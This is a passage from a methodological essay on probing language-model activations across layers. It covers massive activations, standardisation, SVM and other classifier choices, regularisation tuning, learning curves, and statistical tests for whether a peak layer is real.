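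Massive activations also affect only some tokens, mainly the first token of a text and delimiters such as full stops and newlines. In each model that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations in first position, but they rarely did so in later positions. A probe that reads a final full stop, or averages over all tokens, is therefore vulnerable to them. Its accuracy might rise in the last layers just because the large values vanish there. This is unlikely to explain the late rise in Bogdan's curves, because he probed words such as "apple", which should be ordinary tokens.

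Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed words within sentences in 25 models. The largest coordinate reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although Sun and colleagues found massive activations in that Llama model too. This is probably because Llama's tokenizer normally puts a start marker in the first position and Qwen2.5's doesn't, so in Qwen the large values occur at the first word of a sentence. But that explanation is incomplete if *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) is right that massive activations occur at every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. It is safest to print the largest coordinate at each layer for the probed tokens.

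Large coordinates matter to a linear SVM because they can affect w·x through small weights. If one coordinate varies 100 times as much between texts as another, a weight 100 times smaller has the same effect on w·x and adds 10,000 times less to the penalty ½‖w‖². Under strong regularisation, the SVM will rely more on the large coordinate even when the small one separates the classes better.

An SVM with a radial-basis kernel, which compares texts by the squared distance between their activations, has the same weakness. Suppose two activations differ by 80 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of the other 3,071. The first coordinate contributes 6,400 to the squared distance, or 68% of the total, and the others contribute 3,071 combined.

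A dominant coordinate doesn't always ruin a probe. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance. Yet Li and Subramani's ridge probes identified inflections, such as plural or past tense, with an accuracy of 0.969 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.959 halfway and 0.961 at three quarters. Accuracy on the word's base form dropped to 0.610 halfway, then recovered slightly to 0.654. But Gemma-2-2B had a similar dip (0.694, then 0.792) without such a concentration of variance, so large coordinates don't obviously explain the drop. The ridge penalty, 0.01 at every layer, may have been too small to have much influence, and a regression without a penalty makes the same predictions however its coordinates are scaled, provided it has more texts than dimensions.

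### Rescaling the activations

A researcher can rescale activations in several ways, and they solve different problems.

- Centring subtracts the mean of each coordinate. On its own it makes no difference to a linear SVM with a free intercept, since b can absorb any shift.
- Dividing a whole layer by one number, such as the typical distance of its activations from their mean, makes C comparable between layers. Large coordinates remain as dominant as before.
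- Standardising gives each coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes C comparable and also stops single coordinates from dominating. It inflates coordinates that barely vary, though, and these may be mostly noise.
- Dividing each activation by its own norm mimics the rescaling inside the model, apart from the model's learned weights. It is a poor remedy for massive activations. Sun and colleagues show that it shrinks the ordinary coordinates almost to nothing, so that different tokens end up with nearly identical vectors.

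Standardising is a reasonable default for comparing layers. Dividing each layer's activations by a single number is a useful check, because a peak that appears under only one of the two methods depends on how much weight the small coordinates get.

However researchers standardise the activations, they should compute the means and standard deviations from each fold's training texts and apply them unchanged to the test texts. Otherwise the test texts influence the probe's training data, and the held-out score no longer estimates performance on new texts. The effect is often small, but it can be large when the means follow the structure of the experiment.

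Bogdan's food-and-animal test, in which the probe has to transfer from herbivores to carnivores, may be such a case. He seems to have standardised the activations with a separate mean for each food, taken over both kinds of animal. For "leaf", the herbivore texts then deviate from the mean in one direction on average, and the carnivore texts in exactly the opposite direction. A probe that separates plants from meat among the herbivores will therefore tend to give reversed answers for the carnivores, which are the correct answers. This still requires the model to combine food and animal, because otherwise the herbivore texts would deviate in the same direction for leaves and steaks. But successful transfer to carnivores would partly result from the scaling, so it would be weaker evidence that the probe found a general representation of what animals eat.

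Others could copy the procedure in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which standardises each coordinate with statistics from the training texts, applies the same statistics to the validation and test texts, and rejects any probe whose training has not converged. In scikit-learn, putting the scaler and the SVM into one pipeline has the same effect on scaling, because cross-validation then refits both on the training texts in each fold.

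### "An SVM" can mean two different classifiers

An SVM can also draw curved boundaries, by replacing the products between activations with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. The most common choice is the radial-basis kernel,

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ (gamma) determines how fast it falls. To classify a new text, the SVM adds up the labels of the training texts, each multiplied by its similarity to the new text and by a weight found in training.

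A researcher who writes "we trained an SVM" in a paper may have used either of two scikit-learn classes, and their defaults differ:

| | SVC | LinearSVC |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | curved (radial-basis kernel) | linear |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| gamma | "scale" | does not apply |
| Loss | hinge | squared hinge |
| Intercept | free | penalised like a weight |
| Rescaling of activations | none | none |

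Scikit-learn's documentation for *SVC* defines the "scale" setting for γ as 1 / (number of features × variance of the data). If all activations become s times as long, γ shrinks by a factor of s² while squared distances grow by the same factor, so the kernel values don't change. Growing norms are therefore not a problem with SVC's default settings, but they are with SVC(kernel="linear") and LinearSVC.

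The same default is vulnerable to large coordinates, even constant ones that carry no information for the probe. The variance in the formula is computed over all entries of the data matrix together, so it includes differences between the coordinates' means. For example, activations might have 3,072 coordinates, of which one is always 1,000 and the others vary independently around 0 with variance 1. The constant coordinate adds nothing to the distance between any two texts, but it raises the pooled variance from 1 to about 326 and divides γ by the same factor. The kernel value for two typical texts rises from 0.14 to 0.99, so all texts look nearly identical, and the SVM behaves like a linear one with a C of about 0.000002. Centring the activations first prevents this.

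According to scikit-learn's documentation, *LinearSVC* treats the intercept as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, and penalises it like the other weights. If the activations lie far from the origin, the SVM may need a large intercept, which the penalty shrinks. Centring therefore matters for LinearSVC, and the s²C rule is no longer exact. The squared hinge loss also gives more weight to the worst violations, since a hinge loss of 2 becomes 4.

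Bogdan probably used a linear kernel, which a claim about linear decodability requires. With SVC's default nonlinear kernel, his curves would instead show how well texts with the same label cluster together. A curved boundary would also barely improve the fit to the training data, since a flat one can already separate 300 texts in 3,072 dimensions.

### Tuning C within each layer

Rescaling makes C comparable across layers, but the best C can still differ between them, since one layer may represent the property along a few strong directions and another along many weak ones. It is fairer to let each layer use the C that suits it. Choosing C by the test score would be cheating slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing C with an inner round of cross-validation that never touches the test texts:

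1. Split the texts into outer folds, for example six, and use the same folds at every layer.
2. Set one outer fold aside for testing. Split the remaining texts into inner folds.
3. For each candidate C, fit the scaler and the SVM on all inner folds but one and score them on the one left out. Rotate through the inner folds and average.
4. Take the C with the best average, refit the scaler and the SVM on all the texts outside the test fold, and score them on the test fold.
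5. Repeat for every outer fold and every layer.

With 28 layers, six outer folds, five inner folds and nine values of C, this takes 7,728 fits per property, each on at most 250 texts.

The order in which the layer and the penalty are chosen also matters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shortlisted the five best layers with a penalty weight of 1 and only later tuned the penalty, settling on 0.0001 at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. This is a sensible shortcut for finding one good probe, but in a study of layer order it could exclude a layer that would have come first under the weaker penalty.

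After standardising, two unrelated texts in 3,072 dimensions have a squared distance of about 6,144, so the two-text formula gives a threshold of about 0.0003, above which C has no effect. The threshold for a real dataset is often higher, but a conventional grid from 0.01 to 100 may still lie entirely above it. A flat accuracy curve across such a grid is therefore weak evidence that the result doesn't depend on C. It helps to count the training texts that violate the margin at each C. If there are none, larger values are redundant, and the grid should extend downwards until held-out accuracy clearly drops.

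The researcher should report the chosen C for every layer, along with the tuned curve. With few texts, the choice of C is noisy, and a bump in the curve may coincide with a jump in C between neighbouring layers. If the chosen C is at the edge of the grid, the grid was too narrow. The researcher should also decide in advance how to break ties. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* takes the stronger penalty when two do equally well, and the earlier layer when two layers tie.

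The curves for several fixed values of C belong next to the tuned curve. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this with logistic regression probes on TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Across 45 datasets and values of C from 0.01 to 100, accuracy always jumped by 0.291 to 0.321 between layers 8 and 9. Changing C from 1 to 0.1 or 10 moved the average accuracy at any layer by at most 0.012.

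The jump clearly does not depend on C. But a shift of 0.012 can move the peak when neighboring layers have nearly the same accuracy. If the highest-scoring layer changes from one fixed C to another, it is more accurate to report the range of layers that score highest.

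## What changes when another classifier replaces the SVM

Logistic regression, ridge regression, a difference of class means or a small neural network can rank the same layers differently from an SVM, even one with C tuned at every layer, because each responds to different features of the activations. Researchers often pick one of these classifiers out of habit, so it matters whether the hierarchy holds when the classifier changes.

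### What each classifier responds to

The first three methods below draw a flat boundary, as a linear SVM does, but choose the weight vector w differently.

- The difference of means sets w to μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the two classes, and puts the threshold halfway between them. It has no setting like C, and making all activations s times as long changes none of its predictions. But it ignores how the activations spread around their means.
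- Logistic regression turns w·x + b into a probability and minimises the log loss, usually with a penalty on ‖w‖². For a text with margin m = y(w·x + b), the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which shrinks as m grows but never reaches 0. Every text therefore has some influence on the boundary, whereas texts outside an SVM's margin have none. In practice the two methods often give similar boundaries.
- Ridge regression treats the labels as the numbers +1 and −1 and minimises the squared error plus the same kind of penalty. If the label is +1, a score of 3 costs as much as a score of −1, although only the second is a mistake.
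- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) first computes a layer of hidden units, each of which outputs max(0, w·x + b) with its own weights, and then combines them. Its boundary can bend, so it can detect combinations of features that no flat boundary captures.

Ridge regression connects the linear methods. With a free intercept, its w points in the direction

(Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes, I is the identity matrix and k is proportional to the penalty. If k is very large, this is the difference of means. If k is close to 0, it is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), a covariance-corrected difference of means, which gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. With 300 texts in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so some penalty is unavoidable.

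### How two layers can swap places

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, normally distributed with variance 1 within each class. At layer A, the class means differ only in the first coordinate, by 1.2, and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. At layer B, the means differ by 1.6 in the first coordinate, and the coordinates are uncorrelated.

The difference-of-means classifier uses only the first coordinate at both layers. If the classes are equally frequent, its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the gap between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Half the gap is 0.6 at layer A and 0.8 at layer B, which gives accuracies of 0.73 and 0.79.

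The covariance correction turns the direction at layer A by about 39 degrees, from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate does not predict the class on its own, but it is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second cancels part of that noise. The gap between the means stays at 1.2, while the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.6.

| | Difference of means | Covariance-corrected |
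|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Layer B | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The best layer is B by the first method and A by the second. Logistic regression and a linear SVM also give A if there are enough texts and the penalty is weak. With ridge regression, the best layer can be A or B depending on the penalty, and it switches to B once k exceeds about 1.3.

An MLP gains nothing here, because the best boundary is straight. It can gain a lot on a label like the one in Bogdan's food-and-animal test, where the answer is yes for a plant and a herbivore and for meat and a carnivore. Suppose one coordinate shows whether the food is a plant, another shows whether the animal is a herbivore, and the model has not yet combined them. If all four combinations are equally common, the two classes have the same mean and no straight line separates them, yet an MLP trained on all four can combine the coordinates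 itself. A linear probe would only succeed at a later layer, after the model has done so. (Bogdan's split by kind of animal prevents a probe from learning the combination.)

### Seven sentence encoders and four classifiers

An early large comparison shows how much rankings can depend on the classifier. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, compared seven encoders, which each turn a sentence into one vector. They included averaged word vectors, a recurrent network with random weights, and BERT. The nine English probing tasks included predicting sentence length, whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and whether the subject was singular or plural.

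They trained four classifiers on each task, using six training set sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, and tested them on 10,000 sentences. The classifiers were logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and naive Bayes, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class. Because of this assumption, naive Bayes can't use the correlation at layer A and would do no better there than the difference of means.

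Each combination of classifier and training size gives seven scores per task, one per encoder. Eger and colleagues correlated the scores from different combinations and averaged over the tasks:

| Classifiers | Average correlation | Lowest, over pairs of training sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression, random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MLP, random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
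| Random forest, naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| MLP, naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression, naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

These correlations are between the scores themselves. The average correlations between the encoders' ranks were 0.78 for logistic regression and the MLP, 0.21 for the MLP and naive Bayes, and 0.15 for logistic regression and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes was at a disadvantage because Eger and colleagues tuned only the other three classifiers. It agreed acceptably with logistic regression only at 100,000 sentences.

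Changing only the training size had a similar effect to swapping logistic regression for an MLP. The average rank correlation between two sizes was about 0.8 for logistic regression, the MLP and the random forest, and 0.63 for naive Bayes. For the worst pair of sizes, it fell to about 0.5 for the first three and 0.17 for naive Bayes.

To find a stable setting, Eger and colleagues determined the ranking with the most support on each task and measured how closely each combination of classifier and training size reproduced it. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences scored highest, with 7.6 out of 9, followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3) and the random forest with 100,000 (7.2). The best MLP settings scored 7.0. They warn that a region of stability is not a "region of truth". The support is partly a vote, and logistic regression and the MLP, which tend to agree, account for half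 the votes.

In an appendix, Eger and colleagues test class imbalance on four yes-or-no tasks, using logistic regression with 10,000 to 30,000 sentences. At ratios of 1:5 and 1:10, scores for swapped words and subject-verb agreement typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with those from balanced data. For subject number and passive voice, the correlation was typically zero. The correlations were slightly lower at 1:10 than at 1:5. In the main analysis, they set correlations to zero if the p-value exceeded 0.2, which with seven encoders removes anything below about 0.55. If they did the same in the appendix, a reported zero could still be a moderate correlation.

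The study ranks encoders rather than layers, so its numbers don't apply directly to layer hierarchies. The encoders come from different training methods and have between 300 and 4,096 dimensions, whereas neighbouring layers of one model have the same size and share most of their residual stream. The broad order of layers may therefore be more stable than the order of encoders, but the exact peak could be less stable, because neighbouring layers often have nearly the same score. The method of correlating whole sets of scores still applies to layers, as does the warning that agreement between two classifiers doesn't guarantee agreement with a third.

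### Three linear probes, three peak layers

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave the model contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain text, and trained probes at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction it would follow. The two outcomes were equally frequent.

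| Probe | Peak layer (of 32) | Balanced accuracy at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 14 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 |
| Covariance-corrected difference of means | 26 | 0.97 |

All three probes are linear and are meant to detect the same outcome in the same model. Yet their peaks span 12 layers, or 38% of the model's depth, so a researcher would call the signal "middle" with one probe and "late" with another. This spread is larger than the gap between single objects and analogies in Bogdan's small model, where the centres of the two ranges are 8 layers apart, or 29% of the depth.

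How much this matters depends on how much accuracy each probe loses at the other probes' peak layers, which the peak scores don't show. At least one curve may be nearly flat. A figure caption gives a balanced accuracy of 0.97 for a linear probe at layer 12, the same as the covariance-corrected probe's peak at layer 26. If the caption refers to the covariance-corrected probe, that probe's peak layer is close to arbitrary. But the caption may instead combine the best score with the layer used in another experiment.

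The directions differ more clearly than the layers do. The absolute cosine between the difference of means and its covariance-corrected version averaged 0.022 across layers, hardly more than the 0.012 expected of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Logistic regression had a cosine of 0.069 with the first and 0.296 with the second. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the three probes equivalent as classifiers, but the difference of means had an accuracy of 0.81 and the covariance-corrected probe 0.97. The difference of means barely improved on the 0.80 reached by a classifier given only the type of conflict, the prompt styles and which instruction was in the system prompt. The covariance-corrected probe also scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, with logistic regression second.

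Probes with different directions can also be almost equally accurate. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), trained probe weights pointed in different directions from vectors built from contrasts between groups, but the two methods classified three kinds of medical failure with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%.

### When an MLP changes the order

If an MLP probe scores higher than a linear probe by the same amount at every layer, the ranking of layers stays the same. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained linear and MLP probes at 42 layers, on tasks about the reasoning a model writes before its answer. On a task with three classes, the MLP scored about 7 points higher than the linear probe across layers. On another task, both reached about 80% in layers 10 to 25.

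The overall shape also changed little in other comparisons. Li and Subramani's MLP probes gave curves with broadly the same shape as their ridge probes for base forms and inflections. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes improved accuracy in preliminary tests, but the curve for Qwen2.5-VL-7B still rose until layer 20 and then fell.

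The gain can also be concentrated in early layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that an MLP added at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers of main interest, but about 6 points at layer 0 of a small Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer) on a bracket-matching task. The paper suggests that the encoding there is partly nonlinear and becomes linear in deeper layers. A gain like this makes a property appear at an earlier layer with an MLP than with a linear probe.

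The largest reversal comes from Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, who tested whether Gemma-2-2B's activations already determine the right next word. One readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer and needs no training. The other added a correction from a trained MLP before that step. The table shows the first layer at which each readout passed its threshold:

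| Prompts | MLP readout above 0.5 | Logit lens above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | 1 | 19 |
| Geography ("Paris is the capital of") | 7 | 22 |
| Arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") | 11 | 21 |
| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | 19 | 18 |
| Analogies ("hot is to cold as big is to") | 20 | 17 |

Analogies come last with the MLP, as expected if layers form a hierarchy, but first with the logit lens. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.7.

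The logit lens is a fixed linear readout, and a trained one could find directions that it misses, so this isn't a fair comparison of linear and nonlinear probes. The thresholds also differ, and geography and analogies never reach 0.5 with the logit lens. Billa's trained logistic regression probe exceeded 93% at every layer, which leaves little room for any order. For arithmetic, the choice of summary matters too. The two readouts pass their thresholds ten layers apart, but within the last eight layers, where the logit lens rises from zero, they score best at adjacent layers (22 and 23).

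### How powerful a probe should be

These results bear on an old dispute about probe capacity, meaning how complicated a function the probe can learn. Those who prefer simple probes worry that a powerful one will learn the task itself. In Billa's weekday prompts, for example, the layer 1 vector at the final comma may contain little more than "Wednesday", but an MLP can learn from other prompts that Thursday comes next. Its score at layer 1 would then reflect what the probe learned about weekdays.

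A simple probe, on the other hand, may miss information that is present. Researchers at first needed a nonlinear probe to read the board from a small transformer trained on the game Othello. Neel Nanda later found that a linear probe worked if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The colour of a piece depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, so it has the same structure as the food-and-animal label. The linear probe had failed because the researchers trained it to predict the wrong property, which they could not tell from the nonlinear probe's success.

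Belinkov describes several positions in between. One is to report accuracy against complexity for a range of probes. Another is to measure description length, which also counts the probe's complexity. A third is to measure selectivity, which compares accuracy on real and arbitrary labels. He notes that a few studies found higher scores with complex probes but similar rankings. He calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal, though, and adds that rankings can flip when selectivity is the score.

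A probe with maximum capacity is a poor choice for layer curves. Because of the data processing inequality, a perfect probe with access to all tokens would give a flat or falling curve, without the usual hierarchy. A linear probe is a sensible default, provided the conclusion is that a property is "linearly readable" and not simply "represented". An MLP is still worth running to show how much of the layer order depends on the probe being linear.

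A probe with more capacity doesn't always score higher. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a linear method restricted to three components did better than full logistic regression with up to 200 labelled texts, but worse with 500 or more. Bogdan's 300 objects fall between those sizes. The better probe can also depend on the texts. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the difference of means scored about the same as logistic regression on most kinds of medical text but 0.070 AUROC higher on clinical notes.

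### Comparing the order of layers

A researcher can test whether an order depends on the classifier as follows:

1. Keep the texts, labels, folds, token position and score the same for all classifiers, and standardise the activations using each fold's training texts.
2. Run at least three classifiers of different kinds, such as a difference of means, a tuned logistic regression or linear SVM, and a small MLP. Logistic regression, a linear SVM and lightly penalised ridge regression are too similar to count as three.
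3. Train the MLP from several random starting points and average the scores, since its result depends on where training starts.
4. For each property, compute the rank correlation between the classifiers' layer curves, and compare the ranges of layers that score close to the maximum.
5. Put the properties in order separately for each classifier, using the same rule, and check whether the order is the same.

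*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its analysis with an SVM and a probe based on class means. But its main probe is trained on several tokens, while the other two use only the last one, so any difference in their results could come from the classifier or from the tokens.

Two classifiers can disagree about which layer is best even when their rank correlation is high, so a high correlation is not enough. Suppose they agree on the five worst layers of an eight-layer model, but one ranks the top three as layers 4, 5, 6 and the other as layers 6, 5, 4. The rank correlation is 0.90, yet the peak has moved by two layers. The last step matters most because the hierarchy depends on the order of the properties.

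How the classifiers disagree suggests what to check. If only the difference of means peaks at a different layer for a property, correlated coordinates are a likely cause, and ridge regression with a range of penalties should show the peak moving. If only the MLP finds a property earlier, either the model encodes it there nonlinearly or the probe is computing it. Bogdan's gap between single objects and pairs is a good case to test with an MLP. Once attention has brought both words into one vector, an MLP may be able to compute some of the relations itself, which would move the peak for pairs towards the peak for single objects.

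## How many texts the probe needs and whether a peak exceeds the noise

Two researchers using the same classifier and settings can find different peak layers because one has 100 texts and the other has 2,000. On some layers, a probe reaches moderate accuracy with a few examples, while on others it needs more examples but eventually reaches higher accuracy. Every score also contains random error, so the highest of many scores is often highest only by chance.

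### When learning curves cross

A learning curve shows a probe's held-out error against n, the number of training texts. Suppose the error is 0.15 + 1/√n at layer 5 of a model and 0.05 + 3/√n at layer 20. In each formula, the constant is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the other term is the extra error from training on a finite sample.

| Training texts | Error at layer 5 | Error at layer 20 |
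|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

The property looks like an early-layer property with 100 texts and a late-layer property with 1,600. A hierarchy can therefore appear because one property has more texts than another. In Bogdan's study, the single-object probes were trained on 250 objects at a time, while the word-pair dataset has only 120 texts in total.

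Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, describe a case in which the curves have to cross. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is whether the number of ones at certain fixed positions is odd. One representation is the label itself with occasional errors. A probe can copy it immediately but never does better than its error rate. The other representation is the raw string. A probe that doesn't know which positions matter can only guess at first, but after slightly more than d strings it can usually solve for the positions and make no further mistakes. (This requires solving equations, which a linear SVM can't do.)

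They also tested the three layers of ELMo, a text encoder older than BERT, on parts of speech:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 461 examples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Loss, 474,838 examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Lower is better for both loss and description length. Description length is the sum of the probe's losses as its training set grows, or roughly the area under the learning curve, so it favours layers from which a probe learns quickly. By this measure, layer 0 is best with few examples and layer 1 is best with many. By loss, layer 1 is best both times, and only layers 0 and 2 swap places. The paper says that the best choice changes under both measures as the data grow, but for loss that is true only of its test on handwritten digits,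 where the representation with the lowest loss at 60 examples had the highest of three at 31,936. Eger and colleagues found a similar dependence on training size for sentence encoders.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the target loss instead of the amount of data. Their simplest measure is the number of examples a probe needs to reach that loss. For a loss of 0.1, ELMo's layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 did not reach it. With 461 examples, no layer reached the target, so the measure correctly gives no ranking.

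Which layer needs fewer texts still depends on the target error. In the invented example, the probe reaches an error of 0.25 with 100 texts at layer 5 and 225 at layer 20. It reaches 0.15 with 900 texts at layer 20, but never at layer 5. It is safer to plot the learning curves and report the peak layer at several training sizes. With 300 texts, training on 60, 120 and 250 is enough to see whether the peak layer is still changing.

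Too few texts can also hide a property completely. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed Qwen3-8B for the most frequent letter in a word. With a pool of about 100 words, which left about 26 training words per fold, accuracy on new words was 0.358, hardly better than the 0.309 from always guessing the commonest answer. With a pool of 6,000 words, it was 0.845 against 0.256. They caution that the two runs also differed in the number of examples and in which layers they probed. (When they split the small pool at random, so that the same words could appear in training and test data, accuracy was 1.000 with a peak at layer 2, which they attribute to memorisation.)

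### The error of a single score

If a probe classifies n independent test texts with true accuracy p, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 75% accuracy and 120 texts this is 4.0 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 67% to 83%.

Bogdan's 120 word-pair texts are not independent, however. They are 60 pairs, each in both orders, and a probe that gets "church" and "organ" right will often get "organ" and "church" right too. If the probe always gets both orders right or both wrong, there are effectively 60 texts and the standard error is 5.6 points. If the outcomes for the two orders have a correlation of 0.5, it is 4.8 points. The range is wider for the analogies. If every valid text has an invalid partner, there are 400 texts from 50 analogies, and the standard error at 75% accuracy ranges from 2.2 points if all texts are independent to 6.1 points if the probe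 always gets all texts of an analogy right or all wrong.

The formula also treats the probe as fixed, but a new sample of training texts would change the probe's weights. With a few hundred texts in thousands of dimensions, this can affect the result as much as the choice of test texts. Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem, because the training sets of different folds overlap, so their results vary less than results from fresh samples would.

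### Comparing two layers on the same texts

Neighbouring layers can be compared even with error bars of 4 points, because both layers' probes classify the same texts. A text that is difficult at one layer is usually difficult at the next, and these shared difficulties cancel when we compare the layers text by text.

Suppose the probe at layer 10 gets 90 of 120 independent texts right and the probe at layer 11 gets 84 right, a difference of 5 percentage points. They disagree on 12 texts, with the layer 10 probe right on 9 and the layer 11 probe right on 3. If each probe were tested on a separate sample of 120 texts, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points. Testing both on the same texts reduces it to 2.9 points, because only the 12 disagreements contribute to the difference.

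McNemar's test divides the squared difference between the same two counts by their sum, which gives (9 − 3)²/12 = 3.0. This is below 3.84, the usual 5% threshold, so even a gap of 5 points on 120 texts could be chance.

The same reasoning gives the number of test texts to plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two layers, a researcher needs roughly

7.84 q/δ²

independent texts, where q is the share of texts on which the layers disagree. If q is 10%, a difference of 5 points takes about 310 texts and a difference of 1 point about 7,800. Many layer curves have plateaus where the differences are smaller than that.

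*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a pilot study to estimate how much data probing needs. The researcher runs the two probing configurations being compared on a small dataset, then uses a bound from learning theory to find a training size at which an error as large as half the difference between their scores is very unlikely. Zhu and colleagues checked the recommended sizes by simulation, repeatedly drawing test texts and counting how often McNemar's test detected the difference. They aimed for at least 80%.

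One comparison used logistic regression to predict tense from BERT and from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. BERT scored higher, but establishing this took 4,096 test texts, corresponding to 16,384 training texts; 1,024 test texts were too few. Depending on the pilot, the bound gave between 158,315 and 4,600,037 training texts, which is 10 to 280 times the number that worked. The simulation is therefore more useful than the bound, which also grows with the inverse square of the observed difference. If a pilot underestimates the difference by a factor of three, the bound becomes nine times larger.

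More data will not help distinguish two classifiers if they perform equally well. Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish logistic regression from an MLP at detecting swapped words, even with 16,384 test texts, and they advise against collecting data for such a comparison.

Their method does not cover comparisons between different properties, because McNemar's test needs both scores on the same labelled texts. A layer hierarchy depends on such a comparison, since one property must peak earlier than another. Resampling the texts can handle this comparison.

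### The highest of 80 scores

Suppose a property is equally decodable at all 80 layers of a model, with a true accuracy of 75%, and each layer's score has an independent standard error of 4 points. The highest of 80 independent normal values is on average 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring layer will score about 85%, and chance alone determines which layer it is.

Real layers share texts and much of their residual stream, so their errors are correlated. An error common to all layers raises the whole curve equally. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected peak drops to about 79%, which is still 4 points too high.

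The bias grows with the number of layers. If the errors were independent, the best of 28 layers would score about 83%, so the 80-layer model would appear nearly 2 points better even if the two were equally good. Acharya and colleagues avoided this by probing 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. In preliminary runs, they had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances to score high.

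### Bootstrap, permutation test and held-out selection

Three procedures deal with different parts of the problem. The bootstrap shows how much the peak layer depends on the sample of texts:

1. Decide what counts as one item. In Bogdan's data it would be an object, a word pair in both orders, or an analogy with all its valid and invalid texts.
2. Draw as many items as there are in the dataset, with replacement, and take all the texts of each.
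3. Assign items to folds so that all copies of an item are in the same fold. Otherwise the probe would be tested on texts from its own training data.
4. Retrain the probes at every layer on this sample and record each property's peak. Properties measured on the same texts should share the same draws.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. Report how often each layer was the peak and how often one property peaked before the other.

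If relations peak later than single objects in 990 of 1,000 samples, the order is stable. If analogies peak later than relations in only 600 of them, the data do not establish the order of those two.

With 28 layers and six folds, retraining the probes for 1,000 bootstrap repetitions takes 168,000 fits per property. Resampling only the original held-out predictions is faster, but it ignores the variation from training. Retraining uses only about 63% of the distinct items in each repetition, so it compares the layers at a smaller training size, and their ranking may change if their learning curves cross. When layers score almost the same, how often each one wins across the bootstrap samples is also only a rough guide, since tiny differences decide the winner.

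A permutation test on the maximum asks whether the best score is higher than chance would produce, given that the researcher looked at every layer:

1. Shuffle the labels between items, keeping the texts of an item together. For the analogies, this means swapping "valid" and "invalid" for all the texts of randomly chosen analogies.
2. Rerun the whole analysis, including any tuning of C, and record only the highest score over all layers.
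3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as high as the real one, counting the real result as one of them.

The selection bias affects the shuffled runs as much as the real one, so it needs no separate correction. But a significant result only shows that the property is decodable in at least one layer, not that the peak layer beats the others.

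To test that, one can work with the held-out outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For each item, calculate how far its average outcome at each layer is from its average over all layers. Then randomly flip the signs of all the deviations of an item together, average over items, and record the largest average at any layer. After many repetitions, this shows how large a peak to expect if the true curve is flat. Flipping an item's deviations together preserves the correlation between layers. (The test is approximate, since it assumes that deviations in either direction are equally likely when the curve is flat.)

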